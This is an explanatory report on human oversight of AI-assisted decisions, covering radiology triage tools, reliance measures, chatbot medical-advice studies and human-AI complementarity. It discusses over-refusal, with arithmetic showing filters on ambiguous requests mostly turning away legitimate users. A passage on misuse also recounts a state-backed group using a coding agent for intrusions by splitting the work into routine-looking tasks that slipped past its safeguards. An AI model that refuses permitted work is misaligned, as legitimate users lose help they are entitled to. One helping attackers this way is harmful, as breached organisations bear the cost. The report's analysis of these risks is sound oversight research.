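# Human-AI Collaboration and Safety: Designing AI-Assisted Decisions for Human Oversight

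## What does it mean to make a decision with an AI system?

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies a prediction, a recommendation or a piece of work, and a person has some say in the outcome. Banks make such decisions about loans, employment offices about job seekers, and doctors about patients. Organisations and lawmakers often treat the person as a safeguard, expecting them to notice the software's errors and step in. The usual name for this is human oversight, the deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce harm. How much protection it gives depends on what the person does, when they do it, and how much power they have to change the result.

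An emergency department might use an AI tool to look for signs of bleeding inside the skull on CT scans (X-ray images assembled into slices) of patients' heads. Patients with such bleeding need treatment quickly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to illustrate its framework for human oversight. In its example, the tool highlights suspect regions of the scan and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading medical images, interprets the scan and decides what to report. A senior colleague audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for a decline in the tool's performance over time.

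Hospitals have had tools of this sort for years. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* describes an emergency department that installed one from the company Aidoc in 2018. Before then, its radiologists read scans in order of arrival. Afterwards, every relevant scan went to the software automatically, and the software notified the radiologist's workstation of any suspected bleed, so radiologists read scans in order of urgency.

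US regulation defines this kind of triage software more narrowly than the tool in Gaube and colleagues' example. Under the federal rule, as reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, the software notifies clinicians that a scan deserves early review, but does not mark a location in the image or remove any scan from the queue. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Product Classification*, it gives clinicians no other information from its analysis. A tool that draws a box around the suspected bleed therefore falls outside this category.

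### Who acts, and when

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises. The tool suggests a bleed, the radiologist reads the scan, and no report goes out until she signs it. But a hospital could set up the same software to draft the report itself and send it after ten minutes unless the radiologist stops it. Or the software could send every report immediately, with a senior radiologist auditing a sample at the end of the month.

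*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts such arrangements by whether the system can produce an output without the person. If the radiologist must sign the report, the system cannot issue it without her. She is a "human in the loop", whom Baum and Laux compare to a gate. If she can only veto the report, it goes out by default, and she is a "human on the loop", whom they compare to a switch. A well-known scale of automation, from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), puts these two arrangements on neighbouring steps. At level 5 the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the two arrangements differ in kind, not just in degree of automation. If the radiologist is called away, a report that needs her signature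 is delayed, while one she can only veto goes out unchecked and may be wrong.

With a monthly audit, the reviewer can have the tool retrained or its settings changed, but she cannot alter a report that a surgeon has already acted on. She can stop a report only if she reviews it before it takes effect, however many hours the review takes. A hospital that held all its reports overnight for a batch review would still let her stop each one. Baum and Laux also describe people who exercise control in advance by setting limits on what the system may do. Their example is a car's emergency brake, which acts too fast for any driver to veto, although someone can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. The hospital's equivalent would be choosing how suspicious a scan must look before the tool flags it.

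One product can combine several of these arrangements, with a different one for each decision. In the emergency department with the Aidoc software, the radiologist still makes the diagnosis, but the software flags some scans as urgent without needing anyone's approval. If it misses a bleed, the patient's scan stays in the queue while flagged scans move ahead of it. The hospital can truthfully report that a radiologist reads every scan, even though nobody may have checked the order in which the scans are read.

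*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that developers choose how much autonomy to give an AI agent, a system that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal with little human input. They can choose less autonomy than the technology would allow, so better software does not by itself settle which arrangement is right. The paper describes five roles for the user, in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator, for example, directs the work and calls on the agent for help. On this account, a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a limited agent that runs unattended has a lot.

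### Users, reviewers and the people affected

The user of an AI system works with it to get something done, the reviewer checks its output, and the person affected lives with the result. In the hospital, the patient is the person affected, and the senior radiologist who audits old cases is a reviewer but not a user. The radiologist on shift is both a user and a reviewer. Gaube and colleagues stress that these are roles rather than individuals. When a radiologist overrides a wrong output, she is both diagnosing a patient and overseeing the tool. She may also report a pattern of errors to the people responsible for the system as a whole.

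This double role is convenient because the user is already looking at the output, but it also creates a conflict. The radiologist wants the tool to help her get through the queue, yet reviewing its output sometimes requires her to stop and doubt it. Baum and Laux think organisations should treat this overlap as a design problem. The overlap is especially common with AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the person who gives an agent a task must usually also approve its actions, judge whether its steps are safe and foresee their possible consequences.

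Two reviewers with the same formal power can differ in how independent their judgement is. One radiologist studies the whole scan before looking at the tool's output. Another starts from the region the tool highlighted and checks whether it looks like blood. Both must sign before the report goes out, so both are humans in the loop. But if the tool highlighted the wrong place, the second radiologist is less likely to notice. Baum and Laux treat independence as a separate dimension because you can't tell from a person's place in the process how she reached her opinion.

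The patient has the most at stake and usually the least control. Someone with a head injury cannot inspect the reading queue and may be unconscious. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even people better able to object may not know there is anything to object to. It also warns that both the organisations using a system and the people subject to it may wrongly assume that a human operator will catch whatever goes wrong.

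### Accepting and overriding

Researchers use the term "reliance" to describe what a person does with an AI's output. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring correct output. Appropriate reliance means accepting the output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

| | The person accepts the output | The person overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
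| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance: the tool flags a real bleed and the radiologist reports it | Underreliance: the tool flags a real bleed and the radiologist dismisses it |
| **The AI is wrong** | Overreliance: the tool misses a bleed and the radiologist reports a clear scan | Appropriate reliance: the tool misses a bleed and the radiologist finds it |

These terms refer to behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes overreliance from trust, which is a state of mind. A radiologist may distrust the tool and still accept its output because forty scans are waiting. Overreliance can also occur without an explicit recommendation. American-style triage software never declares a scan clear, but a tired reader can take the absence of a flag as reassurance. Automation bias, the tendency to give automated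 advice more weight than the evidence warrants, is one of several causes of overreliance.

Counting how often people agree with an AI system is not enough to show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 scans contain a bleed, and that an AI tool flags 45 of these along with 95 of the 950 clear scans. The tool is right about 900 scans and wrong about 100. A radiologist who accepts every result will also be right 900 times, but she will let through all 100 errors, including five missed bleeds. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) says that to rely on AI appropriately, a person must be able to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice, and then act on the distinction.

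The table leaves out what the person would have decided alone. Some researchers therefore ask people for an answer first, show them the AI's advice, and record whether they change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to define four outcomes. When the person is initially right and the AI is wrong, she can keep her answer (correct self-reliance) or give it up (overreliance). When she is initially wrong and the AI is right, she can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep her answer (incorrect self-reliance). Relative AI-reliance is the share of her initial mistakes that she corrects when the AI is right, and relative self-reliance is the share of her correct initial answers that she keeps when the AI is wrong. Someone who always defers to the AI has a relative AI-reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero.

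Researchers do not fully agree on the definitions. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the usual account of appropriate reliance but notes that the literature does not define the term well. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) calls a person over-reliant when she trusts AI advice that is worse than the answer she would have reached unaided. Suppose the radiologist accepts the tool's answer when it misses a faint bleed that she would also have missed. She has over-relied according to the table, but not according to this comparative definition, because the tool's answer was no worse than hers. The table is easier to apply because it requires only the correct answer, but the comparison comes closer to showing what harm the reliance did.

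Both approaches assume that there is a correct answer. For a head scan there usually is one, even if it emerges only later. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that there may be no such benchmark when people consult a chatbot about a career or a moral dilemma, and that a chatbot's answer can also be partly right. Overreliance may still cause harm in these cases, but it is much harder to measure.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

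The terms for describing reliance come from older research on autopilots, alarms and industrial control systems. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse means neglecting or underusing it. Abuse means that designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for the effect on human performance.

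Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance, where a well-meaning operator trusts the machine too much. Their "disuse" corresponds to underreliance. In current discussions of AI safety, "misuse" generally means the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, and this report uses the word in that sense.

They traced much disuse to false alarms, and in particular to designers who ignore how rare the condition is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. In the invented hospital, the tool wrongly flags only one clear scan in ten, but clear scans are so much more common than bleeds that 95 of its 140 flags are false, or about two in three. A radiologist who begins to ignore the flags because most of them have been false will sooner or later ignore a real one.

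Abuse does not fit in the two-by-two table, because the person who commits it never sees the scan. Parasuraman and Riley observed that this kind of automation tends to leave the operator with whatever role the machine happens to create, and can promote both overreliance and disuse. A plausible example would be a hospital that installed the tool and then halved the time allowed for each scan. Its radiologists would start accepting wrong outputs, and anyone who investigated only the radiologists would miss the cause.

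### What oversight is for

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If scans stop reaching the hospital's AI server, the radiologist must notice that the absence of a flag is no longer informative, then work through the queue unaided. She needs to know what state the system is in and be able to do the whole job herself, but her skill at judging individual flags hardly matters.

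A radiologist needs judgement to catch an AI tool's errors, because the tool appears to be working and most of its output is sound. The errors must be detectable from what she can see, and she must have the knowledge to recognise them, or an override button will be of little use to her. Her intervention must also work when she makes it.

The most ambitious aim is for the person and the AI together to do better than the better of the two alone, which researchers call complementarity. This standard counts the person's mistakes as well as the AI's. In the invented example, a radiologist who overrode every flag would correct all 95 false alarms but also dismiss 45 real bleeds, and the patients would be safer if she had accepted every flag. Complementarity requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so that oversight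 reduces the harm done by the AI without adding too much harm of its own.

Organisations often promise oversight without specifying which of these they mean, or whether the person has the means to do it. The EDPS describes a system that Polish employment offices used between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had the formal authority to override any classification, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

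Gaube and colleagues say such arrangements create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. A person's involvement makes an AI system safer if less harm occurs with her in place than the same system would have done without her. Otherwise the system only looks safer, even if she has a relevant job title or signs off on its decisions.

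## How do everyday use and deliberate misuse affect safety?

The hospital's bleed detector will give the same answer for a given scan whoever is on shift, but what happens to the patient also depends on the radiologist, the length of the queue and how the hospital has told staff to handle flagged scans. A claim that the tool is safe is therefore incomplete without a description of who will use it and for what. Engineers in older industries take this for granted, but people in AI still argue about it, largely because some users set out to do harm.

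### Safety as a property of the whole system

The best-known statement of the engineering view is in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) by Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents in fields such as aviation, spaceflight and chemical production. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts work together and no part has it alone. An inspector cannot tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining a single valve, because the same valve may be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another.

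Leveson also separates safety from reliability, because a system can cause an accident even when every component does exactly what its designers specified. The hospital's software might find bleeds at its advertised rate, and the radiologists might read every scan competently, but a patient could still die because the software missed her bleed and moved other people's scans ahead of hers. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this risk.

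Traditional safety engineers assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, the speed limit and the weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call this "downstream" safety in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Research on the most advanced AI models is mostly "upstream", meaning that it concerns what a model can do, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, before anyone has applied it to a particular job.

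In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the AI community has put too much faith in the upstream approach. They write that the assumption that safety is a property of the model is so common that hardly anyone states it. They think it explains why companies spend heavily on red teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour before release) and why policymakers look for a threshold of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

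Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, responded with *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He agrees with much of the original but rejects its blanket claim. He says that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of deployment, and that working out which takes skill.

The case for safeguards in the model is strongest where the developer cannot choose its users. A hospital knows its radiologists and can train them or withdraw the tool. A company that offers a chatbot to the public knows little about most of its users. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it cannot observe the users at all. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add that a single model can assist cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, so a safeguard built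 into it could reduce several kinds of harm at once. They argue that, for the most severe harms, action by users or the organisations deploying the model would come too late or be too small.

That argument is persuasive for weapons, but it does little to address the risk to a patient whose scan is in the wrong place in the queue, because a model that refuses every dangerous request can still harm people who ask it honest questions.

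### Honest users and good answers

The clearest experiment on everyday use is an Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) help ordinary people decide what to do about a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

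The team then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which for most people meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. The team collected 600 responses from each group.

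| | Models given the full scenario | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| **Named at least one relevant condition** | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| **Chose the best course of action** | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* puts the rate of naming one at more than 40% for people who used search tools and about 35% for those who used chatbots.

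The models had an easier task when working alone because they received the whole scenario as the doctors had written it, while participants had to decide which details to type. Even then, the models did less well on the question that matters most to a patient, choosing the wrong course of action more than four times in ten. Still, the drop from 94.9% to about a third is very large, and the transcripts help show where it occurred.

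Some of the loss happened before the model gave any useful answer. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out information the model needed. Users supplied more later in seven of those 16. Across all the conversations in the study, the models mentioned a relevant condition between 66% and 73% of the time, depending on the model, well below their rate without users.

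An even larger share was lost after the chatbot had shown a correct answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. The users' final lists were hardly better, at 38.7%, so users were not good at picking out the correct suggestions. Leaving out a correct suggestion counts as underreliance, but that term wrongly suggests stubbornness, since the chatbot had given users a mix of right and wrong suggestions and little means of telling them apart.

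Small changes in wording also affected the chatbot's advice. In one scenario, a student had a sudden, severe headache, the typical sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is one of the bleeds the hospital's tool is meant to find. Two participants sent a chatbot very similar descriptions. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A real patient who followed the second recommendation might never have been scanned.

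Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 questions from a medical exam benchmark, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its human users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. They then replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic tests with human users before any public deployment in healthcare.

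### Do newer models close the gap?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. They expected newer models to do better on benchmarks but did not know whether real users would benefit. Two years later there is still no clear answer, though several studies are relevant.

A trial in China comes closest to repeating the Oxford study. According to the trial tracker Syfrah (2025), the trial enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025 and gave each one of 48 short medical cases. Participants wrote a first guess, consulted either a DeepSeek model or a search engine, and answered again. This design would show whether people improved on their own judgement, which the Oxford study could not measure. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, contains no results.

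Developers could also try to draw out the information that users omit. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap" and points out that doctors have always closed it by taking a history. A chatbot skips this step if it waits for a well-formed question. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors reached the diagnosis they finally accepted from the referral letter and the history alone in 66 cases.

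*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested something like a history-taking chatbot with real users. The study, offered to 5,960 American adults through the Google Health app, compared a chatbot with minimal instructions against two versions of an agent that led people through structured preparation for a doctor's appointment. Independent clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better fitted to each patient's circumstances, and about equally safe. Users of the structured agents more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. The results are encouraging evidence that design can recover some of what people leave out, but weaker evidence about decisions, because someone can feel ready for an appointment without understanding how soon she needs one.

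The user's background also matters. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with an LLM named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases and task differed from those in the Oxford trial, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of training. But a medical student knows which findings to report and can recognise a plausible answer, the two steps where the Oxford participants had the most trouble.

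Even when a model is tested alone, its performance depends on the format of the test. In early 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much of that figure came from the test itself. The original prompts required a single-letter answer and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma emergency and found that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter in none of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in prose.

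The second half of the paper shows that natural conversation does not necessarily improve the models' results. On the original study's 60 cases, six models gave acceptable answers 81.8% of the time with the exact prompts and 78.7% with patient-style messages and free-text answers. Many of the free-text answers told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present, and a single-turn test can't count the conversation that should follow in a chatbot's favor. A hospital or regulator would therefore learn less about a model's safety from either figure than it might expect.

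*Testing the Black Box* (2026), which set out to study health chatbots under ordinary conditions of use, found that the products changed without traceable version numbers, so nobody could reliably repeat an experiment. This makes it harder to settle how everyday use affects safety. Doctors have the same problem when a patient brings in a chatbot's advice, because they cannot reconstruct what it told the patient a few hours earlier.

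### A tool that stays in the drawer

In the Oxford study, people used the tool and got little from it. A trial in British general practice shows the effect of rarely using a tool, which Parasuraman and Riley called disuse.

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomised 205 practices rather than individual patients. They gave 96 practices AI-enabled stethoscopes and training, while 109 carried on as usual. The practices had about 1.55 million registered patients in total. The stethoscope records heart sounds and an electrocardiogram for 15 seconds, and three algorithms with regulatory approval check the recording for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) and heart valve disease.

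After 12 months, the practices with the stethoscopes had not found more heart failure than the other practices. Their rate of new diagnoses was 0.94 times as high (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The team had also hoped that general practitioners would catch more cases before patients were hospitalized, but found no difference.

The usage figures partly explain this. The practices recorded 12,725 examinations by 972 clinicians, or about 13 per clinician in a year. Even if every examination was of a different person, the device reached fewer than 2% of the registered patients. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that many practices rarely used the device or stopped using it. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Mihir Kelshiker, one of the trial's lead authors, says this was because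 the device added steps to a consultation and did not work well with the practices' electronic records.

Results were very different where doctors did use the stethoscope. Medcalf reports nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses among patients examined with it as among patients who were not, and three times as many irregular rhythms. This evidence that the technology works is weaker than the evidence for the trial's overall result, because doctors decided whom to examine and presumably used the device when they already suspected heart trouble. The researchers compared examined patients with similar ones elsewhere, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The common summary of the trial, based on these figures, is that the technology works and doctors failed to use it. That may be right, but the first claim is less certain than the overall result. *AI Stethoscope Speeds Detection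 of Three Heart Conditions in GP Trial*, from Particle.news, also notes a drawback of using the device, a high rate of false positives for heart failure.

In a smaller study that Hinze describes, researchers examined 357 patients with both an ordinary stethoscope and an AI one. The AI stethoscope detected 92.3% of cases of significant valve disease, compared with 46.2% for the ordinary one. Only 13 patients had audible valve disease, so the difference amounts to about six people. Trained study coordinators, not general practitioners, operated the AI stethoscope, so the study tested the device but provides little evidence about whether a doctor with ten minutes per patient would use it.

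Not using a tool is a safety failure only in the sense that the tool might have prevented harm. Patients in the TRICORDER practices, for example, appear to have been no worse off than before. The danger is greater when an organisation has removed another protection because it expects people to use the new one, or when users disable a safeguard that others rely on, as some do with AI agents' approval prompts.

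### Requests that look the same

Unlike the people discussed so far, someone who deliberately misuses a system wants the harmful outcome, so better training or a clearer interface would only help them reach it.

A model usually can't tell a user who intends harm from an honest one. Suppose someone asks for a program that lists every computer on a network that is running out-of-date software. An administrator needs the list to install updates, and an intruder needs it to choose a target. Both may send the same request and receive the same program. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, in which a fraudulent email lures someone into opening a malicious page or file. The email itself is ordinary, perhaps a reminder about a deadline. The danger lies in the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so the model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to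 write emails at all.

Some requests are much less ambiguous. Very few people have a good reason to ask a public chatbot for help producing a nerve agent, and the harm could be immense if someone succeeded. Refusals suit such cases because they take effect before any harm is done, apply to every user, and don't require a person to be on duty. When a model's weights are public, trained-in refusals may be the only safeguard the developer can supply, and whoever runs a copy then controls that safeguard.

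Refusing ambiguous requests can block many legitimate users because misuse is rare, a problem Parasuraman and Riley also described for alarms. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests for help with network security, 100 of them from attackers. A filter that catches 90 of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will turn away 9,999 legitimate requests. More than 99% of the requests it refuses will be legitimate, and many will come from people defending the systems that the attackers want to enter.

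A developer can learn more by looking at whole accounts than at single messages. A request for a list of outdated machines reveals little by itself, but it is much more suspicious alongside questions about a company's staff, a draft email to its finance department and a search for places to sell data. Several accounts with similar activity at the same hours may belong to one group, which a developer couldn't tell from a single conversation. This kind of monitoring reduces privacy, because the developer must keep and analyse what people type, including the great majority who have no ill intent. Patterns can also mislead, since a professional security tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, will look a lot like a criminal.

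Human investigators can sometimes settle such cases. They can compare the account with reports from other companies, check whether a supposed target has complained, and reassess the user's intent. They can also notify victims and the police, which a refusal does not do. But investigators are few and work slowly, so software has to select the cases they review. Like the senior radiologist with her monthly audit, they usually arrive after some of the work has been done, so they can prevent further harm but can't undo what has already happened. Honest users also face the risk that a stranger may read their conversations, or that a mistaken ban may cut them off from a tool they need for work.

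In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a case that shows why a developer needs more than refusals. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes how a group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent against about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The model's safeguards did not prevent the intrusions, and many of the tasks looked like routine technical work when viewed individually. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it identified them and notifying affected organisations. People who could examine the whole campaign were able to end the group's use of those accounts, but only after some organisations had been breached.

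Under vetted access, people assess users before the developer gives them access to a model's most dangerous capabilities. Applicants, such as a hospital's security team or a laboratory that studies viruses, must show who they are and why they need those capabilities. This provides context that the text of a request lacks, and lets the model help approved users with work it would refuse to do for anyone else. Vetting tends to favour large institutions. A student, an independent researcher or a small charity may have an equally good purpose but no way to prove it, and even successful applicants must hand over personal details and wait. Approval also does not show what a person will do afterwards, so monitoring is still necessary.

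### How experts rank the two dangers

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of risk, including "overreliance and unsafe use". They ran three rounds of a Delphi study, in which experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their answers.

The experts named weapons and cyberattacks more often than any other risk when listing the three that worried them most over the next five years, with 26.8% including them. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth. When experts rated how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be, weapons and cyberattacks stayed near the top, but overreliance and unsafe use fell to 20th out of 24.

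Part of the difference may come from who answered. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, while everyone chose from the full list of concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked risks outside their field because those were prominent, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. The top of that scale covered catastrophes such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Overreliance mostly causes harm one patient or one decision at a time, in unconnected places, so the total is probably hard to add up mentally.

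For weapons and cyberattacks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was 21% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. These are averages of personal judgements, not measured frequencies, and each expert had to imagine what the precautions would be. Every risk on the list, including overreliance, was given at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions in place. There is some reason to doubt that figure, but overreliance's low rank does not show that it is harmless. The experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to it.

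They also judged users and members of the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible for dealing with them. They assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Hospitals that use a radiologist's review as their main safeguard instead give much of the responsibility to someone who didn't choose the software and doesn't control how many cases she has to review.

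## Do people and AI decide better together than apart?

A radiologist and an AI tool together can do worse than the tool alone, because her mistaken overrides can outweigh her corrections. A hospital that relies on her review assumes that the two together will do better. Complementarity is a higher standard, which requires the pair to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. Most of the arrangements that researchers have tested don't meet it.

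### When does review help?

Suppose an AI tool is right 90% of the time. The reviewer corrects a share r of its errors and spoils a share w of its right answers. The accuracy of the final decisions is then:

accuracy = 0.9(1 − w) + 0.1r

The first term counts the right answers she keeps, and the second counts the errors she fixes. Without her, accuracy would be 0.9, so review helps only if 0.1r is greater than 0.9w, or w is below r/9. A reviewer who corrects half the errors therefore improves accuracy only if she wrongly overrides fewer than 5.6% of the right answers. In the invented hospital, where the tool reads 900 of 1,000 scans correctly, she would fix 50 of its 100 errors, and wrongly overriding 50 of the 900 correct readings would cancel that benefit.

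Suppose an AI has accuracy a, and a human reviewer corrects a share r of its wrong answers but changes a share w of its right answers to wrong ones. Review improves accuracy only if w is below r(1 − a)/a. This limit gets stricter as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Share of right answers at which a reviewer who corrects half the errors stops helping |
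|---|---|
| 70% | 21.4% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a diagnostic tool that is right in 90% of cases, used by doctors who are right in 80%, and considers how often the doctors could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If a doctor always enters her own diagnosis, and her mistakes are independent of the tool's, she will correct 80% of its errors but also replace 20% of its right answers with wrong ones, so overall accuracy will drop to her own 80%. To improve on the tool while correcting that many errors, she would have to overturn fewer than 8.9% of its right answers, which she can do only if she has some way of knowing when to override it.

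The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. The invented tool misses five bleeds. Suppose the radiologist finds four of them, corrects none of the tool's false alarms, and wrongly reports bleeding on 40 scans that the tool had correctly cleared. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86.4%, but I doubt many hospitals would object to 40 unnecessary follow-ups if four more patients got treatment in time. A hospital should weight each kind of error by the harm it does and compare the weighted totals.

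### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes.

The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means one group averaged 2.3 points lower than the other.

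| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for deciding | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

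People did much better with AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Both findings can be true because, when the AI is better than the people using it, they improve by moving towards its answers but miss some of the possible gain whenever they wrongly overrule it.

In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) gives the examples of spotting deepfakes and diagnosing medical cases. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a summary or an image. The gain on creation tasks could easily be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes. The statistical evidence for a difference between creation and decision tasks is stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in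 routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each did the whole job, and then the person chose between their answers.

Results differed most by whether people or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on different tasks. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which shows complementarity because the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone.

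The formula implies that the two groups behaved very differently. To get from 73% to 90%, the bird classifiers must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never spoiled a right answer. The hotel reviewers must have spoiled at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers, and more if they corrected any errors. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so the limit on w was the same, but the groups differed in how well they chose when to override the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. This is plausible, but the experiments were not designed to test it.

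An average of such varied results is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences between studies, not sampling error. Many participants were crowdworkers doing unfamiliar tasks, and most experiments measured overall accuracy, which can hide a reviewer's success at catching rare but serious errors. The gain over people alone may also be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, a common sign of publication bias. The comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone showed no such sign.

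### Does the result hold for newer AI?

Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI, and there was some reason to think the loss was fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at the studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss.

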